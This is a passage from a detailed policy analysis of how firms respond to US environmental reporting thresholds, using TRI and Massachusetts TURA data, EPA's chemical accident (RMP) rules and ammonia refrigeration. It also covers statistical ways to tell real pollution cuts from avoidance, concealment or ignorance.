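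Tom Beierle of Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, raised the last possibility as a discussant at the workshop. Massachusetts had asked facilities to use less of these chemicals, and managers who reported a reduction may have been doing what the state wanted. Beierle wondered whether "program-regarding behavior" had led them to choose that answer on the form. He also noted that many advocates count lower use as an improvement in itself, because it reduces the risk of accidents in transport and at the plant. Snyder acknowledges that the state program gave facilities extra reasons to reduce their use, but has no way to separate those that cut back to meet the state's goals from those that wanted to stop reporting.

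The answers therefore show that many facilities moved from above the threshold to somewhere below it. They don't show an excess of facilities just below 10,000 pounds, because a facility that stopped reporting might have dropped to 9,900 pounds or to 2,000. They also don't prove that any facility cut its use to escape the register.

The TURA data could support a better test than this one. An analyst could check whether plants that use 11,000 pounds cut their use by 10% more often than plants that use 20,000. A business slump or a state campaign should affect both groups, but a 10% cut would let only the first group stop reporting. An analyst could also look for a shortage of plants just above 10,000 pounds, one of the two signs the standard bunching method relies on. The 2004 paper includes neither test.

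### How much of the decline may be an artifact

Snyder next estimated how much the 2,630 cases mattered for the state's pollution trend. The analysis covers only chemicals and industries that had been subject to TURA from the start, so that changes in the rules wouldn't affect the totals. It treats releases as zero where a facility stopped reporting for any reason other than falling below the threshold. For the facilities that did fall below it, Snyder tried three assumptions:

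- Releases drop to zero as soon as the facility stops reporting. Anyone who adds up the figures on the register makes this assumption, usually without stating it.
- Releases continue but shrink each year at the average rate for facilities that still report. By this measure, a year's total releases are about 95% of the previous year's. The figure is 80% for on-site releases, which leave out waste shipped elsewhere.
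- Releases stay at their last reported level indefinitely. This is the worst case.

The results for total releases, in millions of pounds, are as follows:

| Year | As reported | Projected | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| 1995 | 36.5 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| 1998 | 33.0 | 41.6 | 43.5 |
| 1999 | 20.0 | 28.8 | 31.3 |
| Change, 1991 to 1999 | −53.9% | −36.4% | −30.9% |

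The gap widens because the missing releases accumulate. Each year, facilities that had accounted for 2% to 4% of the previous year's releases dropped below the threshold, and the worst-case estimate includes all of those releases in every later year's total. By 1999, they add 11.4 million pounds to the 20 million that facilities reported.

Reported releases fell by 53.9% from 1991 to 1999, and worst-case releases by 30.9%. The difference of 23 percentage points is 43% of the reported decline. In pounds, releases fell by 23.3 million as reported and by 14 million in the worst case, a difference equal to 40% of the reported decline. Under the middle assumption, about a third of the percentage decline would be an artifact.

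The estimated decline in on-site releases depends much more on the assumption about unreported releases. Reported on-site releases fell by 71%, but in the worst case the true decline was 38%, so nearly half of the reported decline could be an artifact. If unreported on-site releases instead shrank at the average rate of 20% a year, the true decline was about 65%, and the artifact accounts for only 9% of the reported decline.

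To support the worst case, Snyder looked at 287 instances in which a facility dropped below the threshold and later reported on the chemical again. Releases were on average 796 pounds higher when reporting resumed than when it stopped. But these facilities had increased their use enough to cross the threshold again, so, as Snyder acknowledges, they are a poor guide to the ones that stayed below it.

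The worst case is also too high for some plants, because a plant that uses less than 10,000 pounds of a chemical in a year can hardly release more than that. For example, a plant that released 40,000 pounds before its use of the chemical fell would still be counted at 40,000 pounds a year. In the last year before reporting stopped, releases averaged about 17,000 pounds, and the large margin of error suggests that a few very big releases raised the average. Capping each facility's assumed releases at 10,000 pounds could therefore lower the 43% figure considerably.

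The result also depends on which years are compared. From 1990 to 1999, reported releases fell by 36.7% but worst-case releases fell by just 0.6%, so nearly the whole decline over that period could be an artifact. Snyder prefers to start in 1991 because off-site releases jumped between 1990 and 1991. The end date also matters, because more than half of the reported decline from 1991 to 1999 took place in the last year. From 1991 to 1998, releases fell by 24% as reported and by 4% in the worst case.

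Beierle also questioned the starting year because all three estimates begin from the same figure in 1990. They do so because they count only facilities that reported at some point and then stopped, which leaves out those that used less than 10,000 pounds throughout. Beierle argued that a true worst case would include some unreported releases in the first year too. Snyder concedes that such facilities are just as much of a problem, but says researchers can do little to identify them. If these facilities had together released a steady 10 million pounds a year, the worst-case decline from 1991 to 1999 would have been 25% instead of 31%, though it would have been larger if they had been cutting their releases quickly.

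Beierle also objected that the results might depend heavily on the 72% prediction for facilities that gave no reason. Snyder checked this in the version of the paper in the workshop proceedings. Counting a facility as below the threshold only if its predicted probability exceeded 75% reduced the maximum artifact from 43% of the decline to 24%. Dropping the predictions and counting only facilities that gave being below the threshold as their reason reduced it to 15%.

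The 15% figure assumes that every facility that left the question blank had stopped releasing the chemical, so it is not a better estimate than the 43%. Facilities answered in about a third of the cases. If those that didn't answer resembled those that did, the figure would be about three times 15%, or 45%, which is close to the original result. The regression therefore makes little difference to the total, which depends mainly on whether the two groups were alike. The evidence on that is mixed.

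Even with these uncertainties, the direction of the trend is clear. Releases fell under every assumption.

### Facilities that look clean because they didn't report

Regulators and campaign groups also use the register to rank facilities. Snyder sorted facilities into four equal groups each year by their releases, labeling the lowest quarter "excellent" and the highest "poor", to see how many would change groups if the worst-case releases were included.

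The paper reports that 45% of rankings changed group between the two methods, but its own table implies 55%. Of the table's 6,590 yearly rankings, 2,950 (45%) are in the same group under both methods. For on-site releases, the text gives 43% and the table implies 57%. The paper appears to have reported the unchanged share as the changed share. The abstract of the journal version repeats the 45%.

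Other figures in the paper do match the table. In the worst case, 66% of the "excellent" ratings should have been lower, and 24% of the "poor" ratings should have been better. Using only facilities that gave a reason themselves, Snyder puts these error rates at 33% and 7%, and the overall error rate at 25%.

The "excellent" group is the least reliable because a facility that has stopped reporting counts as having no releases. The group should contain a quarter of the rankings but contains 47%, presumably because so many facilities tied at zero. In 277 cases, a facility went from "excellent" to "poor" when Snyder added back its last reported releases. A list of the worst polluters is more reliable because a facility can get onto it only by reporting large releases.

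Snyder declined to apply any of these percentages to the whole country. From 1990 to 1999, facilities in Massachusetts reported average releases of 22,971 pounds, compared with 166,368 pounds elsewhere. Smaller facilities are probably closer to the thresholds, so more of them would drop below, and the state's program gives them more reason to do so. But the federal thresholds are higher for many uses, so more releases go unreported from the start.

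The paper recommends that anyone using the federal data check whether a policy changed the number of chemicals that facilities report on, as well as the pounds they release. It also recommends repeating the analysis using only facilities that reported on the same chemicals throughout. Snyder suggested that EPA add the Massachusetts question to the federal form, or eliminate the thresholds. John Dombrowski, an associate director in EPA's TRI program and the other discussant, replied, "to be honest, that's not going to happen." EPA was then considering whether to raise some thresholds to reduce paperwork.

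Dombrowski confirmed that EPA staff knew about the problem. They saw facilities "popping in and out of reporting" from year to year and wondered whether the facilities were still releasing the chemicals in the years they didn't report.

### When EPA lowered the cutoff for lead

EPA's *Lead and Lead Compounds; Lowering of Reporting Thresholds* (2001) lowered the threshold for lead from the general thresholds of 25,000 and 10,000 pounds to 100 pounds, starting with the 2001 reporting year. The change showed what had gone unreported below the old thresholds, which stayed in place for lead in stainless steel, brass and bronze.

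According to Snyder, the number of facilities that reported on lead rose from 1,997 in 2000 to 8,444 in 2001, and their reported releases rose from 374 million pounds to 443 million. EPA's *2001 Toxics Release Inventory Data Release Questions and Answers* (2003) counts forms instead of facilities and finds a similar increase, from 2,025 to 8,561. EPA warned readers not to conclude that lead pollution had increased, because the newly reporting facilities may have been releasing lead for years without having to report it.

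The increase in reporters is evidence of truncation, but it provides almost no evidence about avoidance. The new threshold is a hundredth of the old one for most uses, so it brought in facilities that had never used close to 10,000 pounds. The figures don't distinguish a plant that had always used 600 pounds of lead from one that had held its use at 9,900 pounds to stay off the register, because both had to start reporting in 2001.

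The old thresholds also seem to have missed less lead pollution than the number of newly reporting facilities implies. Snyder attributes about half of the increase in reported releases, 33.5 million pounds, to facilities that hadn't reported on lead the year before. That is under 8% of the 2001 total, although these facilities made up at least three-quarters of the reporters. Beierle had described the thresholds as based on the assumption that small users add little to total releases. For lead, that was roughly right nationally, but it could be badly wrong for a town where one of the newly reporting facilities is the main source.

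The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government, argued that the rule would impose substantial compliance costs on thousands of small businesses. Snyder cites an EPA estimate of $80 million for the first year. Divided among the roughly 6,400 additional facilities, that is about $12,000 each, although EPA made the estimate before it knew how many would report. A cost of that size would give a plant slightly above a threshold a real incentive to cut its use of the chemical, at least in the first year.

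Dombrowski suggested a way to use such changes to check Snyder's results. EPA had lowered its thresholds for several chemicals already on the register, so some facilities must have reported on one of these chemicals under the old threshold, dropped below it, and then had to report again under the new one. Their new reports would show how much they released while using less than the old threshold amount. The worst case would be realistic if those releases were close to the last ones they had reported before dropping out, but not if they were much smaller. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

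### The search for a later test

Four web searches and one search of a preprint archive in late 2026 found no published test for bunching at any TRI cutoff, including the ten-employee one. None was specifically for studies of the short form that some facilities can file instead of a full report, so a study of the cutoff for using the short form may exist.

*Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds* (Bennear 2005), by the same researcher, is the closest candidate. It uses evidence from TURA and, judging by its title, seems to test avoidance more directly. Duke University's record of the paper gives a date but no journal, and the text does not appear to be public.

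Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) note in *Toxic Assets* that facilities appear in the TRI and disappear from it when the amounts they handle cross a reporting threshold, but they do not test for bunching. They study what happened to house prices when EPA added power plants and other heavy polluters to the register, partly because such a large change is easier to interpret than small movements from year to year. They also cite de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), who found signs that facilities had reported some emissions by rule of thumb. If facilities estimate their chemical use in the same way, rounding could create or hide a cluster at 10,000 pounds.

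The gap that Snyder described still affects recent work. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) follows 7,447 facilities owned by listed companies from 1992 to 2023. According to the paper, a facility that disappears in a given year may have closed or moved below a threshold. The data contain 238,304 yearly records, exactly 32 for each facility, or one for each year. This suggests that they include years in which a facility filed nothing, apparently with its releases set to zero. The paper limits its conclusions to releases observable in the TRI, but any facility that moved below a threshold would still appear to have cleaned up.

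Firms could also dilute a chemical instead of using less of it. The environmental advocacy group EWG (2021) pointed out that a facility could avoid reporting PFAS, even above the 100-pound threshold, if it used mixtures in which each PFAS chemical made up less than 1%. This was possible because EPA had listed PFAS with ordinary chemicals, which have an exemption for low concentrations. EWG did not measure how many firms, if any, did this, and EPA removed the exemption for PFAS in 2023. Before then, a search for bunching at 100 pounds would have missed any firm that avoided reporting by diluting its mixtures.

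The short form's 500-pound limit is one of two untested cutoffs that look easier to study than the main ones, because facilities that file the form still appear on the register by name and chemical. An analyst could check whether unusually few full reports show releases and other waste slightly above the limit. EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule* raised the limit in 2006, and it went back down in 2009. These changes would help to rule out rounding as the cause of any shortage above 500 pounds, because if facilities were managing their waste to qualify for the short form, the shortage should have faded between those years and then returned. Dombrowski remarked at the 2004 workshop that nobody was discussing the short form.

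The ten-employee cutoff is the other, because employment records cover firms on both sides of it. In *Entry and Exit Patterns of "Toxic" Firms*, De Silva, Hubbard and Schiller (2016) matched 752 of the 817 Texas establishments that reported to the TRI between 1999 and 2006 with state records of monthly employment at every establishment covered by unemployment insurance. They used the data to study where polluting firms locate and how long they survive, and found that firms that report to the TRI are less likely to close than others in the same industry.

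The same data could show whether unusually many factories in TRI industries stop at nine employees. The match would be imperfect because the TRI counts hours worked and the state counts people. Other rules also change at about that size, such as OSHA's exemption of most employers with ten or fewer workers from keeping routine injury records. A comparison with industries outside the TRI would help separate the TRI's effect from that of the other rules.

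## Chemical accident rules: inventories kept below the threshold quantity

A facility that crosses an RMP threshold must run a safety program as well as file a report, so it has more to gain by staying below that threshold than by staying below a TRI cutoff. People who work with the rule describe avoidance as common but give few figures. The federal program's only equivalent of the Massachusetts question about why a facility stopped reporting on a chemical is one line on a deregistration form.

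The strongest claim comes from *Accidental Release Prevention Provisions*, a guide by military engineers for environmental managers at US bases. It says that many facilities had changed their processes to stay within the threshold quantities, and that the rule had probably cut accident risk "more by stimulating rule avoidance than by regulating specific processes."

The guide is an appendix to *Status of the 1990 Clean Air Act Hazardous Air Pollutant (HAP) Regulations*, a reference binder that Drek Newton and Lisa Trembly of the Naval Facilities Engineering Service Center compiled for the military services. The binder is undated, but the latest past event it lists took place on May 25, 2000, about a year after the first risk management plans were due. According to its disclaimer, the binder is not official policy and the services did not review it for accuracy. The appendix counts 50 military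 facilities that filed plans by June 1999. It gives no count of those that cut their stocks and didn't need to file, so its remark about avoidance is an informed opinion without data.

Desrosiers (2018), in *Managing Risks Under Legal Thresholds*, a more recent poster abstract for a process safety conference, describes it as common for facilities to keep their quantities below the RMP and OSHA thresholds, but gives just as few numbers. Some companies stay under by "fractions of a percent", which at a 10,000-pound threshold would mean holding more than 9,900 pounds. Others use an OSHA exemption for flammable liquids in unpressurized storage tanks, which doesn't require them to reduce their quantities. Desrosiers is a certified safety professional and writes from experience, but facilities near a threshold are the most likely to ask for advice about it, so the practice may be less common than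 it looks to a specialist.

### Ammonia refrigeration

The best-documented case is ammonia refrigeration, where manufacturers openly sell equipment as a way to avoid the rule. Engineers measure the capacity of these systems in tons, where one ton is the cooling needed to freeze a short ton of water in a day. According to *Optimizing the way we keep space cold*, an overview by the component maker Danfoss, a traditional system needs 20 to 30 pounds of ammonia per ton of capacity, while a "low-charge" system needs 1 to 6.

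Suppose a company is planning a 500-ton cold store. A traditional system with 25 pounds of ammonia per ton would hold 12,500 pounds, which is above the 10,000-pound threshold. A traditional system with 20 pounds per ton would hold exactly 10,000 pounds and would not be covered, because the rule applies only above that amount. A low-charge system with 6 pounds per ton would hold 3,000 pounds.

Evapco, which makes packaged low-charge systems, says demand for them comes mainly from the growing burden of OSHA and EPA rules. It describes staying below a threshold quantity as "a key objective for many owners and operators" who are evaluating designs. Both companies profit if customers worry about the threshold, so they may exaggerate how many do. Still, they would have little reason to advertise a way to stay below it if few customers cared.

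Designers can also take the threshold into account before anyone orders equipment, as many new hog farms seem to have done with theirs. *UFC 4-826-10*, a set of US military design criteria, warns that a system with more than 10,000 pounds of ammonia needs both an OSHA safety program and a risk management plan.

However, companies that choose low-charge equipment to escape the rule would end up thousands of pounds below the 10,000-pound threshold, rather than just under it. At 6 pounds per ton, a system would need a capacity of nearly 1,700 tons to reach the threshold. Danfoss describes typical installations as several parallel systems of 5 to 60 tons each, and a 60-ton system would hold at most 360 pounds. An analyst using the standard bunching method would find a shortage of facilities above 10,000 pounds without a matching surplus just below it, and might wrongly conclude that the missing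 facilities had closed.

Systems well below the threshold are common enough to have their own industry guidelines. The International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration (IIAR) already had guidelines for systems of 500 to 10,000 pounds when it wrote a simpler set for those of 500 pounds or less, according to ammonia21's trade press report *IIAR creates guidelines for low charge ammonia*.

Many systems would be below 10,000 pounds even without the rule. A webinar slide from EPA (2020) shows three groups of about 2,123, 462 and 97 systems, which appear to be in order of increasing size and all above the threshold. It gives no counts for smaller systems, such as those at ice rinks and small food processors. If numbers fall this steeply as size increases, there should be more systems between 9,000 and 10,000 pounds than between 10,000 and 11,000 even if no one avoids the rule. Only a surplus beyond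 that difference would be evidence of avoidance.

### What a facility saves by staying below

The most specific estimate of compliance costs comes from IIAR's *Comments for Docket Number* (2014), a joint letter from industry groups to EPA. The groups put the initial cost of a risk management program at possibly more than $100,000 and the cost of maintaining it at more than $25,000 a year. They gave no source for either figure, and high costs helped their case against a lower threshold for ammonia.

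If the figures are right, the incentive is large. Over 20 years, at a 7% discount rate, they add up to about $365,000 in present value. A company planning a 12,000-pound system would save money by redesigning it to hold 10,000 pounds if the redesign cost less than about $180 per pound removed.

The estimates in Newton and Trembly's binder are much lower. A military base with two covered processes would pay a contractor $40,000 to set up the program, and one with five would pay $110,000. Adding a covered process later would cost $20,000, or roughly $28,000 in 2014 prices. At that cost, the company in the example would pay no more than $14 a pound to avoid the rule. Most of the difference comes from the annual cost, which the military estimate leaves out because existing staff would run the program. Staff time still costs money, so the estimate understates the total cost.

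The industry letter covers only EPA's rule, but a refrigeration plant that exceeds 10,000 pounds must also comply with OSHA's. This probably doesn't double the cost. IIAR and the other groups describe the main program elements as essentially identical, because EPA copied them from OSHA after facilities objected to running two programs. OSHA's standard came four years before EPA's, so owners of ammonia systems already had a reason to stay below 10,000 pounds, and some of the avoidance that people attribute to the RMP may be a response to OSHA.

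The jump in cost is sharper because a facility must have its program and plan in place on the day it exceeds a threshold. It has no trial period to find out whether the extra capacity is worth the expense.

### Enforcement below the threshold

The saving also depends on what a facility must still do below the threshold. IIAR and the other groups told EPA that smaller ammonia facilities already had less costly safety programs that satisfied the general duty clause. EPA's New England office was less confident, and in *Compliance Assurance and Enforcement Focus* (2019) it announced an enforcement initiative aimed at refrigeration systems with less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia, mainly those with more than 1,000.

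EPA planned to send selected facilities four questions, including whether they had done a hazard review, which is a systematic check of what could go wrong. A facility that hadn't done one would violate the general duty clause. Unless the facility had already had a significant release, EPA would offer a reduced penalty if the company agreed to do the review with an expert, meet with local emergency responders and file any missing chemical inventory forms. EPA would then inspect a small subset of facilities to see whether compliance had improved.

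The RMP also requires a hazard review, so a facility that does one anyway saves less by staying below the threshold. EPA (2018) lists one among the safety measures it expects at ammonia refrigeration systems of any age or size. If EPA enforced these expectations consistently, the jump in cost at 10,000 pounds would shrink. But EPA would first have to find the smaller systems, whose owners don't file risk management plans.

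The notice is evidence that EPA worried about safety below the threshold, but not that facilities had chosen their size to avoid the rule. EPA wrote that operators of some of the most dangerous facilities it had inspected were unaware of the hazards of their systems, but it did not say how large those systems were.

### Facilities that left the program

Deregistrations are the only figures on avoidance that cover the whole program. In its February 2026 proposal, EPA quotes a public comment that counted the reasons facilities had given for leaving as of October 2016:

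| Reason for deregistering | Facilities | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No longer uses any regulated substance | 1,998 | 27% |
| Closed | 1,888 | 25% |
| Reduced inventory below the threshold | 1,215 | 16% |
| Other | 934 | 12% |
| Left blank | 1,470 | 20% |

Facilities that still held a regulated substance, but in smaller amounts, therefore made up 16% of the total, or 20% of those that answered. In Massachusetts, 66% of the answers about chemicals that had dropped off the state's register were of this kind. The Massachusetts figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers answers about single chemicals, while the table leaves out any facility that still had another covered process.

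The 1,215 facilities amount to about 70 a year since the first plans were due in June 1999. EPA's draft *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023) counts 11,740 facilities with current plans, so well under 1% of facilities left the program this way in a typical year.

This rate is a poor measure of avoidance. Like the Massachusetts answers, the form doesn't show what led a facility to reduce its stock or how much it still held. The count also leaves out facilities that avoided the program from the start. EPA published the list of substances and thresholds in January 1994, so facilities had more than five years to reduce their stocks before the first plans were due. If the remark in the military guide is accurate, much of the avoidance happened in those years.

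EPA describes the information it collects on the form as minimal and has proposed new questions about safer technologies. The answers could show, for example, which facilities had installed low-charge refrigeration. But the new questions would be optional, and one facility in five has left blank even the existing question about its reason.

### Why a shorter list need not mean less danger

A facility that leaves the program may have become safer, but any later accidents there also stop counting as RMP accidents.

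EPA has cited a fall in reported accidents, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as evidence that the existing prevention programs are sufficient. *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former regulators and scientists, rejects that conclusion. Facilities that dropped below a threshold probably explain little of the decline. If they continued to leave at about 70 a year, the program would have lost roughly 5% of its facilities this way over those nine years, while accidents fell by 45%. These facilities could account for much of the fall only if they had been unusually prone to accidents.

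Estimates of how many people live within reach of a worst-case release can also fall without any change in the danger. According to EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*, an operator may account for a company rule limiting how full the largest vessel can be. EPA allowed this partly to encourage facilities to hold less. If a company limits a tank to half its capacity, the assumed release is half as large, but the estimate will be too low if the company exceeds its own limit.

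Modeling choices can matter even more. The military guide compares eight facilities that stored chlorine in identical one-ton cylinders. EPA's method would have given a danger zone with a radius of 1.3 miles in urban conditions, but six of the eight reported a larger radius, including one that reported 5 miles. Switching to EPA's method would have cut the area of that facility's danger zone by more than 90%, with the same cylinders still on site.

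Changes in the law can also shorten the list. In August 1999, two months after the first plans were due, Congress exempted flammable substances that facilities use as fuel or sell as fuel at retail. A propane dealer could then leave the program without reducing the amount of propane it stored.

### Where a distribution might come from

A bunching test needs the distribution of quantities on both sides of a threshold. Ozaltun and colleagues had this for air permits, but none of these sources gives it for an RMP threshold. The plans cover only quantities above the threshold and record them to two significant digits. For example, 10,400 pounds becomes 10,000, so an analyst cannot examine the first few hundred pounds above the threshold.

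The chemical inventory forms that EPA mentioned in its New England notice are a more promising source. Facilities with at least 500 pounds of ammonia must send these forms to state and local emergency planners every year, so a state's files should include refrigeration systems both above and below the 10,000-pound threshold. An analyst could count the systems in narrow bands around the threshold and check for similar clusters at other round numbers, such as 8,000 or 12,000 pounds.

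The forms have weaknesses too. They cover the whole site, while the RMP threshold applies to a single process, so two separate 6,000-pound systems would appear as 12,000 pounds. A facility may be able to report a range instead of an exact amount, and a range that includes both 5,500 and 9,900 pounds would hide any bunching. EPA also expected forms to be missing for some facilities below the threshold, which would make a surplus there look smaller than it is.

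Even a clear surplus of ammonia systems just below 10,000 pounds would not show whether EPA's rule or OSHA's had caused it, because both rules use that threshold. Chlorine data might distinguish their effects, since OSHA's threshold is 1,500 pounds and EPA's is 2,500. But many users buy chlorine in one-ton cylinders. A site with one cylinder has 2,000 pounds and a site with two has 4,000, so sites would cluster below EPA's threshold, with a gap just above it, even if nobody were avoiding the rule.

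California's registrations might also show chlorine users below the federal threshold, although the problem with cylinder sizes would remain. The military guide lists the state's threshold for chlorine as 100 pounds, so facilities there had to register even if they held far less than the federal threshold.

### Smaller stocks and more frequent deliveries

If the data did show that many facilities had cut their stocks to stay below a threshold, the effect on public safety would depend partly on how they made up for the smaller inventory. A factory that consumes ammonia can hold less at a time by ordering smaller loads more often, which means more truck trips and more hose connections.

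In an invented example, a factory uses 416,000 pounds of ammonia a year. It used to receive 16,000 pounds every two weeks, but now receives 8,000 pounds every week to stay below the threshold. The chance of a serious release from the tank is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the chance of one during any single delivery is 1 in 50,000. Each release empties a full tank or a full truck.

| | Before | After |
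| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliveries per year | 26 | 52 |
| Tank releases per 1,000 years | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delivery releases per 1,000 years | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Total releases per 1,000 years | 1.52 | 2.04 |
| Average pounds released per year | 24.3 | 16.3 |

Accidents become a third more frequent, but the average amount released per year falls by a third. Deliveries still contribute 8.3 pounds a year, because twice as many trucks each carry half as much. The tank's contribution drops from 16 pounds to 8.

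The total risk has fallen if harm is proportional to the amount released, but it has risen if most of the harm comes from accidents that would be equally bad with either load, such as a burst hose that injures the driver. Some of the risk has also moved from the factory's neighbors to people along the delivery route. An accident on the road would not appear in the RMP's accident figures, which include only releases from covered processes.

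The example assumes that the tank stays as safe as before, even though the factory no longer has to follow the RMP's prevention program. If dropping the program doubled the chance of a tank release, the average amount released would return to 24.3 pounds a year, and accidents would be twice as frequent as they were originally. The result depends on how much the program reduces the chance of an accident, and none of the evidence on avoidance shows how large that reduction is.

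If a site stores chlorine in one-ton cylinders, holding less may not reduce the RMP's worst-case release, which is the loss of one cylinder whether the site keeps one or four. Keeping fewer cylinders would still reduce the release in a fire that could burst several at once.

Facilities can also avoid the rule by diluting a chemical. EPA's list covers ammonia solutions only at concentrations of 20% or more, so a plant that switches to a 19% solution is outside the RMP at any quantity. A diluted solution gives off less gas if it spills. But the plant needs more than five pounds of it to get one pound of ammonia, so suppliers must truck in far more liquid.

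Refrigeration mostly avoids this tradeoff because the ammonia circulates in a closed system and the operator only replaces what leaks out. A low-charge design reduces the amount on site without requiring regular extra deliveries. The benefit is smaller if a company instead splits a 12,000-pound system into two unconnected 6,000-pound systems, far enough apart to count as separate processes. The site then falls outside the RMP with as much ammonia as before, although a single failure would release at most half of it.

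## Real reduction, lawful avoidance and concealment

A company leaves EPA's list of regulated facilities if it replaces a large ammonia system with a low-charge one, or if it splits the same ammonia between two separate systems. A company that holds more than the threshold quantity but has never filed a plan is also missing from the list. These three cases have different effects on public safety, but a missing report looks the same in each.

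### Four reasons for a missing report

The cases differ in what happens to the harm and to the running variable, the measured quantity that determines which side of a cutoff a firm falls on.

- Real reduction: the running variable falls below the cutoff, and the harm falls with it.
- Lawful avoidance: the running variable falls below the cutoff, but the harm stays about the same.
- Concealment: the running variable is above the cutoff, and the firm knows this but files nothing or gives a false figure. The harm doesn't change.
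- Ignorance: the running variable is above the cutoff, but the firm doesn't know that it has to report, either because it has never heard of the rule or because it has miscalculated. The harm doesn't change.

Suppose a plant uses 12,000 pounds of solvent a year to clean metal parts, and 8,000 pounds of it evaporate. The TRI reporting threshold for this use is 10,000 pounds. The plant could get below the threshold by installing a machine that needs only 9,000 pounds, or by moving a quarter of the cleaning to a site across town that uses little solvent. Its manager could also enter a false figure of 9,900 pounds in the plant's records, or might fail to report because they have never heard of the TRI.

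| Case | Pounds used at the plant | Pounds in the plant's own records | Pounds released in the town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real reduction | 9,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Lawful avoidance | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Concealment | 12,000 | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Ignorance | 12,000 | No calculation | 8,000 |

The plant files no report in any of these cases. An analyst could identify the two in which it still uses 12,000 pounds from its suppliers' sales records. To tell real reduction from lawful avoidance, the analyst would have to measure the solvent in the town's air, or at least add up purchases across all of the company's sites.

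Concealment and ignorance are harder to separate because they differ mainly in what the manager knew. EPA can fine a plant for not filing in either case, so a list of violations doesn't show which one occurred. The plant's other filings may help. A manager who reports four chemicals and leaves out a fifth knows about the register, but may have made an honest mistake about the fifth. How the manager responds to a letter explaining the rule also helps, since someone who didn't know about it has less reason to stay silent.

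A reduction counts as real whatever its motive. A plant that used less of a chemical because it lost a customer belongs in this category, even if the cutoff played no part. Whether a reduction is real also depends on which harm one counts. Examples are the dispute over whether lower chemical use in Massachusetts was a gain in itself, and the case of smaller ammonia stocks that need more deliveries. A plant that switches from a listed solvent to an unlisted one brings its running variable to zero, but the harm falls only if the substitute is safer.

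EPA has sometimes checked plants' calculations on site. According to its *TRI Data Quality Reports*, these surveys examined whether plants had correctly determined which chemicals exceeded a threshold and how accurately they had calculated their releases. The surveys were voluntary and confidential. Confidentiality makes it easier for a plant to admit a mistake, but a plant that is hiding something can decline the visit, so such surveys should be better at finding honest mistakes than concealment.

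The Hampshire Research Institute instead used a telephone survey, described in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), to examine how much of the reductions that facilities reported came from changes in plant operations and how much from changes in production levels. A survey like this can distinguish the two causes as long as managers answer honestly.

### Minnesota plants that should have reported

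Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, studied compliance with the TRI among Minnesota facilities in 1991. They used statistics to test whether ignorance of the rule mattered as much as deliberate evasion.

Most violators look just like exempt plants, because neither group files anything. Brehm and Hamilton dealt with this by modifying a method called detection-controlled estimation. Their model covers three steps: whether the rule applies to a facility, whether the facility violates it, and whether regulators detect the violation. If the probabilities of these steps are c, v and d, a simple version of the model sorts facilities into three visible groups:

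- The facility files a report: c × (1 − v)
- The facility doesn't file, and regulators catch it: c × v × d
- The facility doesn't file, and nobody catches it: (1 − c) + c × v × (1 − d)

The last group mixes exempt facilities with undetected violators. Suppose that, out of 1,000 facilities, 400 file, regulators catch 20 that should have filed, and the other 580 neither file nor get caught. If regulators catch a fifth of violators, these counts imply 100 violators among 500 covered facilities. If they catch half, the same counts imply 40 violators among 440 covered facilities. To distinguish these cases, a model must include information that affects one probability (coverage, violation or detection) more than the others. For instance, workforce size helps predict whether the rule covers a facility, and inspection frequency helps predict whether regulators would catch a violation.

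Brehm and Hamilton found that variables associated with ignorance of the reporting requirements explained violations better than variables associated with evasion. The violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxic chemicals.

This evidence is indirect, because the model infers what managers knew from the characteristics of their facilities. Size is ambiguous. A small plant is less likely to employ an environmental specialist who knows the rule, but it also has more reason to evade, because reporting costs it more relative to its revenue and inspectors may be less likely to notice it. Firms that successfully hide their chemical use are also difficult for any such model to detect, because their records resemble those of exempt firms.

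Ignorance of the reporting rule may have been unusually common in 1991, because the register was only in its fifth reporting year and the cutoff for manufacturing and processing had dropped to 25,000 pounds two years earlier. Many small plants would have been new to the program. The result is therefore a better guide to how firms respond to a new reporting rule than to how they respond to a decades-old one.

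If the small violators used amounts not far above the cutoff, their missing reports would also leave a gap there that looks like the result of bunching. In Marx's study, charities that failed to file left a similar gap.

### Reported releases and air monitors

A plant that does file can still report a false amount. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton 2006) tests for signs of this across the whole register by comparing the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA's monitors measured. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations.

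This kind of mismatch can arise even if no plant lied. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and businesses outside the TRI, and its readings depend on the wind and its distance from the plant. Truncation bias can also contribute, because releases that drop off the register still reach the monitor.

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Numbers that people invent or guess tend to depart from this pattern.

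Accurate data do not always follow Benford's law, so De Marchi and Hamilton used monitor readings to decide which chemicals' reported emissions should follow it. If the first digits of a chemical's measured concentrations became steadily less common from 1 to 9, they expected its reported emissions to show a similar pattern. The reported emissions of lead and nitric acid did not. The researchers conclude that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of their air emissions for these two chemicals, both of which are heavily regulated.

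Inaccurate figures can come from careless estimates as well as deliberate misreporting. A plant that releases less than 1,000 pounds of an ordinary chemical may report a range, such as 11 to 499 pounds, which EPA's data files convert to a midpoint of 250. Many such entries would produce too many figures beginning with 2, even if every plant reported honestly.

Lead reporting may have improved since then. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) used Benford's law and a regulatory experiment to examine reported lead emissions and off-site transfers over time.

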